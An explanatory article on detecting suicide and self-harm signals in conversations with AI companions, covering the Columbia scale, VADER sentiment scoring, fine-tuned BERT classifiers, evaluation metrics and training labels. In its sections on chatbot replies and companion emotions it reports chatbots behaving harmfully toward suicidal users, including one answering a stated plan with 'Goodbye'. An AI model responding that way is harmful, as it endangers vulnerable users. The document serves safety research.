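# Detecting self-harm signals in conversations with AI companions: sentiment analysis and fine-tuned transformer classifiers

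## What a self-harm detector looks for and where it sits

A self-harm detector is software that reads conversations between people and a chatbot and flags those in which the person may be thinking about suicide or self-injury. Companies run these detectors on conversations with AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for continuing emotional or social conversation. They include apps built for that purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, and general assistants such as ChatGPT when people use them that way. Detection methods range from sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a text is, to transformer models such as BERT, a neural network that reads a whole text at once and turns it into numbers. Developers fine-tune BERT by training it further on examples that people have labelled. When a detector flags a conversation, the app typically shows a crisis referral,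 which is a message or banner that points the user to a helpline or other human support.

In an invented example, a woman has talked to her AI companion most evenings since she lost her job. One night she writes, "I keep thinking it would be easier not to wake up." The app sends the message to both the chatbot, which starts on a reply, and the detector, which returns a score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has set the threshold above which the detector flags a message at 0.60, so the detector flags this one and the app puts a helpline banner under the chatbot's reply. Earlier that evening she had written "my feet are killing me", which scored 0.04 and wasn't flagged. A few minutes after the banner appears, she writes, "Saturday, probably. My sister's away then." That message scores 0.03 and isn't flagged either.

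### What counts as a signal

A self-harm signal is anything in a user's messages that suggests suicidal thoughts, intent or plans, or deliberate self-injury. Clinicians define suicidal ideation as thoughts of ending one's life. It is passive when the person wishes to be dead or not to wake up, and active when they think about killing themselves. Intent means the person has some intention of acting on these thoughts, and a plan is a worked-out way of doing so. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) contrasts "I wish I wasn't here", which is passive ideation, with "I have the pills and picked a night", which is a plan with the means at hand.

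Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) distinguish it from suicidality in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. They still discuss the two together because both often occur in the same people and because AI systems have trouble telling whether a person intends to die.

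The hardest distinction is between early warning signs and general distress. Saltz and Leibowicz list feeling like a burden and feeling cut off from other people among the implicit signals of suicide risk, but many people who are in no danger write such things on a bad day. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked six clinical and domain professionals whether they accepted the definitions of a five-step risk scale, running from no risk to a suicide attempt. Only four accepted the definition of "Early Signs", the step just above no risk, while at least five accepted each of the others. Krishnan and colleagues put hopelessness and feeling like a burden on the same level as a wish not to exist, so a detector built to their definitions would flag messages that one with narrower definitions would not.

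A designer also has to decide whose risk the detector should flag, since a user may mention self-harm because they are worried about a friend or writing a novel. Krishnan and colleagues distinguish the harmfulness of a text from the risk to its author, and point out that researchers call both tasks "suicide content detection". Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a detector that flags both possible suicidal ideation and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. A flag from that detector is therefore weaker evidence that the user is at risk than a flag from one that looks only for first-person risk.

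### The Columbia scale

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) puts the clinical distinctions in order. Three American universities developed it for a 2007 study of treatments to reduce suicide risk among adolescents with depression. In 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration declared it the standard for measuring suicidal ideation and behaviour in clinical trials, according to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*.

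The short form, the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, has at most six questions. The interviewer always asks the first two, asks questions 3 to 5 only if the answer to the second is yes, and then asks question 6, about attempts and preparations. The Columbia Lighthouse Project also has two longer forms that attach a consequence to each answer: *SAFE-T Protocol with C-SSRS (Columbia Risk and Protective Factors)*, which is a full assessment form, and *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen with Triage Points for Primary Care*.

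| Question | What a yes means | Risk level on the SAFE-T form | Response on the primary-care form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wish to be dead or not to wake up | Low | Referral |
| 2 | Thoughts of killing oneself | Low | Referral |
| 3 | Thinking about a method | Moderate | Referral |
| 4 | Some intention of acting | High | Consultation and safety precautions |
| 5 | A plan, with intent | High | Consultation and safety precautions |
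| 6, over three months ago | Past attempt or preparation | Moderate | Referral |
| 6, within three months | Recent attempt or preparation | High | Consultation and safety precautions |

A yes-or-no detector would treat every row of this table alike. On the SAFE-T form, a low risk leads to an outpatient referral, while a high risk means starting a psychiatric admission and staying with the patient until the transfer is complete. The woman's first message belongs in row 1. Her message about Saturday belongs in row 4 or 5, if it means what it seems to.

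The cut-offs between levels are partly a matter of choice. Thinking about a method raises the risk level on one form but not on the other, and the Columbia Lighthouse Project lets each organisation set its own criteria for what happens next. Researchers who build detectors make similar choices when they turn the levels into labels. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) splits the five ideation questions into two yes-or-no tasks, and one call can be positive on both. A call is "at-risk" if the caller has a wish to be dead or non-specific thoughts of suicide, and "high risk" if a method, an intent or a plan is present.

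Language models pick up the order of the levels. Patil and Tao (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, had six models grade Reddit posts on a seven-level version of the scale, and most of the mistakes were between neighbouring levels. That is better than random error, but confusing rows 3 and 4 still swaps an outpatient referral for a hospital admission, or the reverse.

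A more basic mismatch is that the C-SSRS is an interview, in which someone asks about a plan and the person answers, while a detector has only what the user happens to mention. The helpline operators in the Arabic study had separate codes for questions they never asked and questions the caller did not answer, so nobody had to treat a missing answer as a no. A chat log has no such codes, so if a user never mentions a plan, the log does not show whether the user has none or has not disclosed it.

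### Three places to look

A detector can read the user's message, the chatbot's reply, or the conversation so far.

Reading each user message by itself is fast and takes little compute. But the message about Saturday scored 0.03 this way because its words seem harmless without the messages before it.

A detector that reads the whole conversation can make that connection. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes one in which a lightweight classifier reads each user message together with all the previous turns (a turn is one message, from either side) and sorts it as safe, self-harm or harm to others. A second step reasons about the messages marked unsafe, to separate real risk from ambiguous remarks. If it confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot guidance for its reply. Detection can also extend beyond one conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish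 the single turn, the multi-turn conversation, several sessions and the whole account. If the woman had written on Tuesday about not waking up, and on Thursday, in a new session, about Saturday, a detector that starts afresh with each session would have missed the link.

A detector can also read the chatbot's replies, to catch cases where the chatbot makes things worse. Liao and colleagues had a language model play suicidal users in 20-turn conversations with commercial chatbots. Another model separately graded each user turn for risk and each chatbot turn for whether it recognised the risk and whether it did harm. Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, against 5.0 for general assistants. This difference is entirely in the chatbots' replies, so a detector that reads only user messages would miss it. The users were simulated, however, so the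 numbers may not carry over to real ones.

Meta's Llama Guard is one of the tools that classify both user prompts and chatbot replies within a multi-turn chat, as *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes. It is a guard model, a generative language model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe instead of chatting. Its categories include suicide and self-harm, and developers can use it to block a reply that encourages either.

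### The detector and the chatbot's own judgement

The chatbot in the invented case received the same message as the detector. Developers usually train such chatbots to respond to suicidal users with care and to suggest human help, so both systems assess the message and can reach different results.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, describe such a pair in Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of them work. The conversational model is the main safeguard and is trained to recognise suicide and self-injury risk and point users to crisis services. In parallel, a separate classifier monitors the user's text without access to the model's internal state or replies. Its first stage is fast and errs on the side of flagging, and its second, a slower language model, removes false alarms. If the second stage confirms suicide risk, the app shows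 a banner and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. Because the banner depends only on the classifier, it can appear while the chatbot is sensibly discussing, say, a suicide attempt from many years ago.

Anthropic similarly divides the work between a small classifier, which triggers the banner on Claude.ai, and the training and standing instructions that shape what Claude writes. In December 2025 Anthropic published test results for Claude's responses. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios. The two tests used different material and criteria, so the gap does not measure how much a long conversation degrades the model's responses. It is still a reason to want a second check that takes no part in the conversation. However, a small classifier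 is worse at interpreting messages than the chatbot is, and one that reads messages singly has less context.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scans 1,000 messages, 50 of which contain a real signal. This 5% base rate, the share of messages that contain a real signal, is far higher than in ordinary companion traffic.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real signal | 40 | 10 | 50 |
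| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of real signals that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are real signals, here 40 of 78, or 51%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the detector flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Almost half of the flags are false alarms despite this low rate, because harmless messages far outnumber real signals. Accuracy is even less useful than the false positive rate. This detector is right about 95.2% of the messages, and one that never flagged anything would be right about 95%.

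F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example, F1 is 0.625. F1 gives equal weight to missed signals and false alarms, which is odd in this field. If the operator raises the threshold so that the detector catches 28 signals with 10 false alarms, F1 rises slightly, to 0.64, even though the detector now misses 22 people's messages instead of 10.

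Researchers often evaluate detectors that sort messages into several levels by computing F1 for each level and averaging the results, which gives macro F1. Krishnan and colleagues used macro F1 to test commercial moderation services, which platforms use to screen for harmful content, on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. A psychiatrist had graded the posts on four levels. The best F1 for separating the two lower levels from the two higher ones was 0.860. Macro F1 over all four levels was only 0.395, largely because the services kept assigning posts to the most severe level. Every post came from a suicide forum, so neither figure measures how well these services would find a signal among ordinary messages.

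AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real signal scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message. The 50 real signals and 950 harmless messages in the table form 47,500 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the real signal scores higher in 42,750 of them. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

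A model can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) compares two models trained on 5,992 conversations from a crisis text service, with the counsellors' own risk ratings as labels. A transformer had an AUROC of 0.90, and a model based on weighted word counts had 0.88. At the thresholds used, however, the transformer had a recall of 62% and the word-count model 40%. The transformer also had a higher false positive rate (7% against 2%) and lower precision (60% against 76%).

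### Expression and prediction

All of these measures compare a detector's output with a person's judgement of a text. They don't measure how well it predicts whether the writer will go on to attempt suicide, which algorithms have predicted poorly. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies that tried to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records and registries. Recall ranged from 45% to 82%, depending on the outcome and the type of study, and precision from 6% to 17%. At least 83 of every 100 people classified as high risk therefore did not go on to the predicted outcome during follow-up. The AUROCs look much better, at 0.69 to 0.93, but Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

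Much of the difficulty is that the outcome is rare. Spittal and colleagues describe a hypothetical algorithm whose "high risk" label raises a person's odds of the outcome about tenfold. In the general population, roughly 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, so only 0.1% of those labelled high risk would die by suicide within a year. Among people who have just left hospital after self-harm, 16% harm themselves again within a year, so the label would be right 66% of the time.

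The 2022 guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) also advises against using risk tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, as the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains. The guideline asks clinicians to focus on the person's needs. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE drew strong conclusions after including very little evidence in its review. The 53 studies partly answer that objection, though Spittal and colleagues rated most of them at high or unclear risk of bias.

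A companion's detector is less able than a hospital to predict self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz note that past attempts and past self-injury are the most reliable indicators of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to that history. The detector can still pick up what someone expresses now. The woman in the invented case wrote that she would rather not wake up, which is reason enough to offer her help, whatever she would have done on Saturday. A low score doesn't show that someone is safe, because people who keep their thoughts to themselves also score low.

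## Sentiment and emotion scores

Sentiment analysis takes little enough compute to run on every message, but flagging each message whose valence (its positive or negative tone) falls below a set score would be a poor way to detect self-harm. People can write warmly on the night they intend to die, and a student who is not at risk can write furiously about a bad mark. Valence is more informative when a system tracks it through a conversation.

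### How VADER scores a message

Many sentiment tools use a list of words, each with a score. Of these tools, applied mental health researchers use VADER the most, according to *Assessing effective de-escalation of crisis conversations using transformer-based models and trend statistics* (Tripodi, Buda and colleagues, 2025).

To build VADER's word list, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected over 9,000 words, emoticons, acronyms and slang terms, and had ten people rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). They dropped entries whose ratings averaged zero or varied too much, which left just over 7,500. "Okay" averages 0.9, "good" 1.9 and "great" 3.1, while "sucks" averages −1.5, the frowning emoticon −2.2 and "horrible" −2.5.

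VADER looks up every word in a message and counts unlisted words as zero. It then adjusts the scores for context, using rules that Hutto and Gilbert derived from a close reading of 800 tweets. They measured several adjustments by experiment, for instance by having 30 people rate the same tweet with and without an exclamation mark. The values below come from *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader* by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, which is the version of VADER in a Python toolkit for language processing.

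| Cue | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| "Not", "never" or another negation in the three words before | Multiply the word's score by −0.74 |
| "Very", "really" or another booster just before | Move the word's score 0.293 away from zero |
| "Slightly", "kind of" or another softener just before | Move the word's score 0.293 towards zero |
| Capitals, when other words are in lower case | Move the word's score 0.733 away from zero |
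| "But" | Halve the scores before it and multiply those after it by 1.5 |
| Exclamation marks | Move the total 0.292 away from zero for each one, up to four |

The program adds the adjusted scores to get a sum, s, and squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1:

compound = s / √(s² + 15)

If a message has no listed words, s is 0 and so is the compound score. As s grows, the compound score approaches 1 without reaching it. "The book was good" has one listed word, so s is 1.9 and the compound score is 1.9 / √(3.61 + 15), or 0.44. That matches the output in Ecosyste.ms' *VADER Sentiment Analysis*, a copy of the tool's documentation. By convention, a score of 0.05 or more is positive and −0.05 or less is negative. One mild word is enough to make a message positive, since "okay" by itself gives 0.23. Because the program adds word scores instead of averaging them, a long message full of mildly pleasant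 words can outscore a short ecstatic one.

VADER works well for the task Hutto and Gilbert designed it for, scoring sentiment in social media text. On about 4,200 tweets, its scores had a correlation of 0.881 with the average rating of 20 people, compared with 0.888 for a single human rater. But the raters judged only the tone of the tweets, not whether the writers were in danger.

### A warm farewell and an angry complaint

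Suppose the woman in the earlier example ends an evening with her AI companion by writing, "You've been great. My sister has the keys and it's all okay now. It was good talking to you." The listed words are "great", "okay" and "good", and no rule applies:

s = 3.1 + 0.9 + 1.9 = 5.9

compound = 5.9 / √(34.81 + 15) = 0.84

Meanwhile a student writes, "That exam was really horrible. The marking SUCKS!! :(". "Horrible" starts at −2.5, and "really" moves it to −2.793. "Sucks" starts at −1.5, and the capitals move it to −2.233. The emoticon adds −2.2, for a total of −7.226, and the two exclamation marks push that to −7.810:

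compound = −7.810 / √(60.996 + 15) = −0.90

No threshold on this scale classifies both messages correctly. To catch the farewell, the operator would have to flag every message that scores below about 0.85, including the student's and almost all ordinary conversation. To avoid flagging the student's message, the operator would have to set the threshold below −0.90. The detector would then miss both the farewell and the woman's message about Saturday, which scores 0 because none of its words is on the list.

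VADER scored the tone of these messages correctly, since a person asked only about tone would also call the farewell warm and the complaint angry. The farewell is worrying because of what she wrote earlier and because it reads like someone putting her affairs in order. Valence scores don't measure either of these, so a more accurate sentiment tool would rank the two messages the same way.

Adding other dimensions of emotion doesn't obviously help. Psychologists also measure arousal, which runs from calm to agitated, and dominance, which is roughly how much in control someone feels. Mohammad's *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* rates over 55,000 English terms on all three dimensions. Arousal scores would separate the calm farewell from the student's agitated complaint, but a detector that treated agitation as a warning sign would again flag the student.

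A low sentiment score is weak evidence of suicide risk. People who are thinking about suicide often write in bleak terms, but far more people write that way about exams, break-ups and their jobs.

### When the tone itself is wrong

VADER also makes plain mistakes about tone. Tripodi and colleagues at Crisis Text Line, a free text-message counselling service, first tried VADER on the service's conversations and often found negative messages with positive scores. One example they wrote to resemble real texts, "Imma gon end this for good, my life has gone down the drain", scores 0.720 on their converted scale, which runs from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as neutral. On VADER's original scale of -1 to 1, that is 0.44, the same score as "The book was good". The entire score comes from the word "good" in "for good".

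"I feel like everyone really cares about me" and "I feel like nobody really cares about me" both score 0.850, because the source code's list of negations includes "never", "none" and "nothing" but not "nobody".

In companion chats, where users often thank the chatbot, the rule for "but" can let a polite ending cancel out a statement of distress. "Everything was horrible, but you've been good to me" scores 0.38, because the rule halves the weight of "horrible" and increases the weight of "good". With the two clauses swapped, the score is −0.59. The rule is better suited to restaurant reviews, where the last clause tends to give the verdict.

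### Learned scores

A model that learns from whole messages can avoid many of these errors because it can distinguish "for good" from "good". Tripodi and colleagues built one such model, BERT-EV (for "emotional valence"), by adding a few layers to a BERT encoder. It outputs one number from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). A later section explains how an encoder produces such a number.

They trained it on 5,542 posts from Facebook and Twitter and 1,549 synthetic messages. For the synthetic messages, they took words from AFINN, another scored word list, and asked GPT-3.5, then an inexpensive OpenAI model, to use each word in texts written in the voice of a person in crisis or recovering from one. They matched the writing to that of the service's users, whose messages average between a third- and fourth-grade US reading level. Each synthetic message received the score of its AFINN word.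 Labeling data this way takes little effort, but it brings back some of the weakness of word lists, since one word determines the whole message's score.

To test BERT-EV, Tripodi and colleagues had a large panel of online workers rate messages from Reddit, with a median of 80 ratings per message, and kept 385 messages. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on whether the model and the panel put each pair of messages in the same order. BERT-EV scored 0.643, Llama 3.1 8B (a small general-purpose language model) 0.594 and VADER 0.518. Ignoring ties, BERT-EV put about 82% of pairs in the same order as the panel and VADER about 76%, a moderate improvement for BERT-EV. BERT-EV's advantage was in the negative and middle ranges, and Llama did better on the most positive messages.

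Speed also mattered because the team wanted to score millions of conversations and could not send them to an outside company. VADER processed the test set in under a second, BERT-EV took about 20 seconds, and Llama took over two minutes.

The made-up examples show how the three differ on messages like those a crisis service receives:

| Message | VADER | BERT-EV | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
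| A big fight with a best friend | 0.637 | 0.228 | 0.40 |
| Skipping classes, unable to focus | 0.648 | 0.300 | 0.35 |
| Going to "end this for good" | 0.720 | 0.332 | 0.00 |
| "Nobody really cares about me" | 0.850 | 0.335 | 0.00 |
| "Everyone really cares about me" | 0.850 | 0.630 | 1.00 |

BERT-EV correctly identifies whether each message is positive or negative. But it rates the fight with a friend, and even the skipped classes, as more negative than the message about ending it all. The exact order may not be meaningful, because BERT-EV's typical error in cross-validation was about 0.18, larger than the gaps between these messages. Still, nothing in its training would make it score a suicidal message as more negative than a quarrel. Llama's scores look more like a ranking by risk, although it also gives its lowest possible score to someone who feels that nobody cares.

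Emotion classification identifies specific feelings as well as valence. A common model is a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, fine-tuned on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions and a neutral category. It returns a separate score for each label, so one message can be both sad and angry. This would help with the student, whose complaint is mostly anger. The farewell would probably be labelled as gratitude, which is accurate but would not help detect self-harm.

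An emotion classifier also has to distinguish the writer's feelings from other people's, since "my mum is scared" doesn't mean the writer is. Buda, Tripodi and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction of Texters' Explicit Emotion Expressions in Crisis Conversations*, trained a RoBERTa model to separate the feelings that people in crisis state as their own from other mentions of emotion. It reached an F1 of 0.856, outperforming both a pattern-matching baseline and a version trained without synthetic sentences. They then ran it on 338,924 crisis conversations and found that the way people express emotion varies with age. An emotion score tuned on adults could therefore behave differently for teenagers.

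### Adding sentiment to a self-harm classifier

Even if sentiment alone can't detect self-harm, it might help a model that looks for self-harm directly. Deshpande and Warren tried this in *Self-Harm Detection for Mental Health Chatbots* (2021), using social media in place of counselling conversations, which they couldn't access.

First they trained a sentiment model on Sentiment140, a public set of 1.6 million tweets. Its best version correctly classified 80.14% of tweets not used in training. Then they trained a self-harm classifier on Reddit posts. The positive examples came mainly from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and the negative ones from forums about video games and soccer. They also collected posts from a forum about domestic violence, whose posts are usually very negative but rarely mention self-harm.

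The domestic violence posts were a good test of whether models could tell negative valence from risk. When Deshpande and Warren trained models only on the other forums and tested them on these posts, one model misclassified about one post in seven and another one in five. Nearly all of these errors were false alarms, because only two of the posts showed a risk of self-harm. A model trained only on suicidal posts and soccer talk can do well on those forums by treating misery as a sign of risk. The recall of 0.67 reported for this test can't refer to the self-harm posts, because with two posts the only possible values are 0, 0.5 and 1.

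Deshpande and Warren then added the domestic violence posts to the training data, and a recurrent network, which processes text word by word, reached 86.43% accuracy. Giving the network the sentiment model's output as well raised this to 86.69%, a gain that could easily be chance. They concluded that the combination had not helped, and suggested that the sentiment model was too weak or that the self-harm classifier was already picking up sentiment from the words. The second explanation matters more for anyone building a detector now, because a model that processes the full text has access to everything the sentiment score is based on.

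The study's best-known figures, 92.13% accuracy on test posts and 97% on 12,442 newer ones, come from a model that used BERT and, as far as the description shows, no sentiment score. They are easy to credit to sentiment analysis by mistake because the abstract gives them just after describing a different model, the combined one.

Even that model's results don't show that it would work in a chatbot. Half of the examples in the main dataset were positive, whereas self-harm signals are rare in everyday chats. Many of the negative examples were about games, which are far easier to tell apart from suicidal posts than a companion user's complaints about loneliness would be. Deshpande and Warren gave no precision or recall for either result and could not explain why the model did better on new posts than on its own test set. They acknowledged that they never tested it on messages to a chatbot. The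 study is best read as an early demonstration that context-sensitive encodings beat older methods on Reddit posts.

### Emotion in companion chats

Companion chats differ from Reddit posts in that the other party answers, often in kind. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, measured this in over 30,000 conversations that users of Replika, Character.AI and similar apps had posted to Reddit as screenshots in 2022 and 2023. They extracted the text using a vision model, with about 90% accuracy, then scored each turn for eight emotions with the GoEmotions model and for harmful content, including self-harm, with OpenAI's moderation tool.

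In one study, chatbots mirrored every emotion in their users' messages, and the pleasant ones most. The slope relating the emotion score of a chatbot's reply to that of the user's preceding message was 0.33 for joy, 0.31 for love, 0.17 for sadness, 0.11 for anger and 0.09 for fear. If one user message scores 0.6 higher than another, the reply therefore tends to score about 0.2 higher for joy and 0.1 higher for sadness. The path of a chatbot's emotion scores through a conversation was also closer to its own user's than to a randomly chosen user's.

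Some of the other evidence is less convincing. Chu and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.46 between the emotions in a user's message and those in the reply, and test whether this is above zero. Emotion scores can't be negative, so the similarity can't be either, and almost any two texts would have a similarity above zero. They also write that chatbots amplify emotion, because replies to a strongly emotional message score above the chatbots' own average. But mirroring would also raise the scores, even if the replies were no more emotional than the users' messages.

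When a chatbot mirrors its user's mood, averaging sentiment over the whole conversation mixes the user's mood with the chatbot's imitation of it. The imitation is also biased, since the chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than their users did. A distressed user with a cheerful companion would therefore look less distressed than they are. Scoring only the user's messages avoids this.

The moderation tool has a self-harm category, so it is better suited to detecting self-harm than any emotion label. In the first four turns, 164 users and 70 chatbots first crossed its 0.5 threshold for self-harm, compared with almost 2,000 users for harassment. In one exchange, a user wrote that they would try to end their life that night, and the chatbot replied "Goodbye". A sentiment score for that reply would not show how bad it was.

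An operator can't use these numbers to estimate how common such messages are. People post screenshots because the exchange was funny, shocking or touching, and the average one contains only five or six turns. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the collection over-represents extreme exchanges. Some of the self-harm messages may also be role-play or attempts to test the chatbot. The finding about mirroring is probably more reliable than the counts, but both describe chatbots from 2022 and 2023.

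### Following the trend

The best evidence for using sentiment comes from changes over time. Tripodi and colleagues used BERT-EV to score each message from the person in crisis and tested whether the scores rose or fell during the conversation. They used the Mann-Kendall test, which compares every message with every later one and counts how often the later one scores higher. A conversation with 20 messages gives 190 comparisons, so one unusually bleak or cheerful message has little influence.

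The study covers 83,779 conversations with people at imminent risk of suicide. In 59,400 of them, the counsellor and the texter agreed on a safety plan, and in the other 24,379 a supervisor decided that emergency services had to step in. Valence was more likely to rise in the first group. The z-score for the difference is 76.87, in large part because there were so many conversations. Treated as an ordinary comparison of two groups, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27. This is strong enough to help the team study which counselling techniques work, as they intend, but too weak to decide what happens to any one person.

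A significant fall in valence was a stronger signal, but it occurred in less than 1% of conversations, or fewer than 838. Nearly all of these ended with emergency services. Even if all of them had, an alarm based on falling valence would have caught at most 3 or 4 of every 100 emergency cases. In the other emergency cases, the person was in acute danger but their messages showed no significant decline in valence.

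This result may not carry over to AI companions. Everyone in the comparison was already known to be at high risk, so it doesn't show that a trend can distinguish such people from ordinary users. Crisis counsellors are trained to calm people down, but a companion that mirrors sadness may not, so declines could be more common in companion conversations. Tripodi and colleagues have checked BERT-EV's accuracy only on Reddit messages, not yet on crisis texts, and have not tested whether it works equally well for different groups of people.

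This suggests that a clear fall in the user's valence is a good reason for an operator to run a slower and more capable detector over the conversation. It also suggests not cancelling a flag when valence rises, because the woman's farewell would have raised her valence score.

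## Training text and labels

A classifier that looks for self-harm directly must learn from labelled examples. Conversations with AI companions would be the best examples, but researchers can hardly ever get them. The companies that run the apps hold the logs, the users wrote in private, and a log that mentions suicide contains health information that is hard to anonymise. Outside researchers rely on fragments, such as the screenshots that Chu and colleagues collected from Reddit. Most detectors instead learn from one of four substitutes.

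### Four substitutes for companion chats

| Text | Who writes to whom | Main difference from a companion chat |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts | A person to strangers on a forum | One long message that has to explain everything |
| Crisis-line chats | A person in distress to a trained counsellor | The person has already asked for help, and the counsellor asks about suicide |
| Private messages | Friends to each other | The other party knows the writer and can worry, joke or phone someone |
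| Synthetic dialogues | A language model, playing one or both sides | Nobody is at risk, and the text follows a prompt |

Public posts are the easiest training text to collect. In *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory*, Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) gathered 59,607 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts seek support. The median post had 94 words, and a fifth of the posts got no comments. The woman's message to her companion about Saturday had six words. On a forum, she would have had to explain what was going to happen on Saturday, because strangers wouldn't know. Posts therefore give a model few examples of plans that emerge over several short messages.

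Crisis-line chats have turns, and some come with labels because counsellors often rate the caller's risk as part of their job. But much of the evidence in them comes from answers to a counsellor's questions, which a companion may never ask. They also include few ordinary conversations from which a model could learn to recognise harmless talk. Services rarely share these chats, though a later section covers a classifier trained on data from a German helpline.

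Private messages between friends are probably closest to companion chats in tone, with short turns, slang and a lot of small talk, but few people donate them. Synthetic dialogues avoid the privacy problem of real messages, and labeling them takes almost no extra work because the prompt specifies the level of risk. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, has used synthetic dialogues, as have the developers of the detector MindGuard, who also used labels from clinicians. However, a language model told to play a suicidal user may express the risk more clearly than a real person would.

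### Labels from forum membership

The easiest way to label a post is by the forum it appeared in. Posts from r/SuicideWatch count as positive and posts from some other forum as negative, so nobody has to read them. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) uses a typical dataset of this kind, with 231,998 posts split equally between r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers. Any human checks tend to be small. Hasan (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, collected 37,821 posts from r/SuicideWatch and from forums as different as r/bipolar and r/geopolitics, and used human judgement to check a random sample of 756 (2%).

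These labels include both false positives and false negatives. r/SuicideWatch also welcomes people who are worried about someone else, so a father's post asking how to help his son is labeled positive. Posts on r/teenagers are labeled negative even when the writer is suicidal.

The forums' rules also bias the training data. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) compared people's last post elsewhere with their first post on r/SuicideWatch and found a sharp rise in suicidal ideation. It notes that r/SuicideWatch encourages users to describe their own experiences, while moderators on forums such as r/depression filter out explicit suicidal statements. A model trained on these forums can learn to label explicit statements as positive and the same despair, expressed less explicitly, as negative. That would be a problem for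 a companion's detector, because users who don't state their suicidal thoughts explicitly are the hardest to identify.

A model can also separate two forums without learning anything about suicide. It can use cues such as mentions of homework and phones on r/teenagers, or apologies for writing so much on r/SuicideWatch. The test posts usually come from the same two forums, so a model that relies on these cues can still score very high accuracy. In a companion app, the harmless and worrying messages can come from the same person on the same evening, and most of these cues no longer help to tell them apart.

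One remedy is to choose negative examples that resemble the positive ones, as Deshpande and Warren did with posts about domestic violence. Another is to test the model on different text. The Reddit posts in *Two-Stage Voting* are mostly explicit, so the researchers also tested their system on 1,605 machine-written posts that only imply suicidal thoughts.

### Ratings by experts

Alternatively, someone can read the text and judge how serious it is. An early large effort to do this was the University of Maryland dataset, described in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018). The researchers started with 11,129 Reddit users who had posted on r/SuicideWatch. Four specialists in suicide risk independently rated 245 of these users, and paid online workers rated 865, including the same 245.

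The specialists' consensus ratings were no risk for 36 users, low risk for 50, moderate risk for 115 and severe risk for 44. Labeling users by forum membership would have marked all 245 as positive, including the 35% rated as no or low risk.

A rating is only useful if another qualified person would give the same one. The simplest check is the share of cases on which two raters agree, but this can be misleading when most cases are harmless. Suppose two people read the same 100 messages and each flags 10, but only 5 of those are the same. They agree on 90 messages. If they had flagged 10 each at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p₀, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

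κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle and can handle more than two raters. By convention, a value above 0.8 is considered reliable.

In the Maryland study, alpha averaged 0.81 across pairs of specialists. It was 0.84 for the two with detailed instructions and 0.77 for the two with only short definitions of the risk levels. Among the online workers it was 0.55. They mostly erred towards caution, rating 51 of the 115 moderate-risk users as severe. Researchers keep using such workers because they are cheap. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) puts the cost at $0.09 per person rated, against an estimated $5.35 for an expert.

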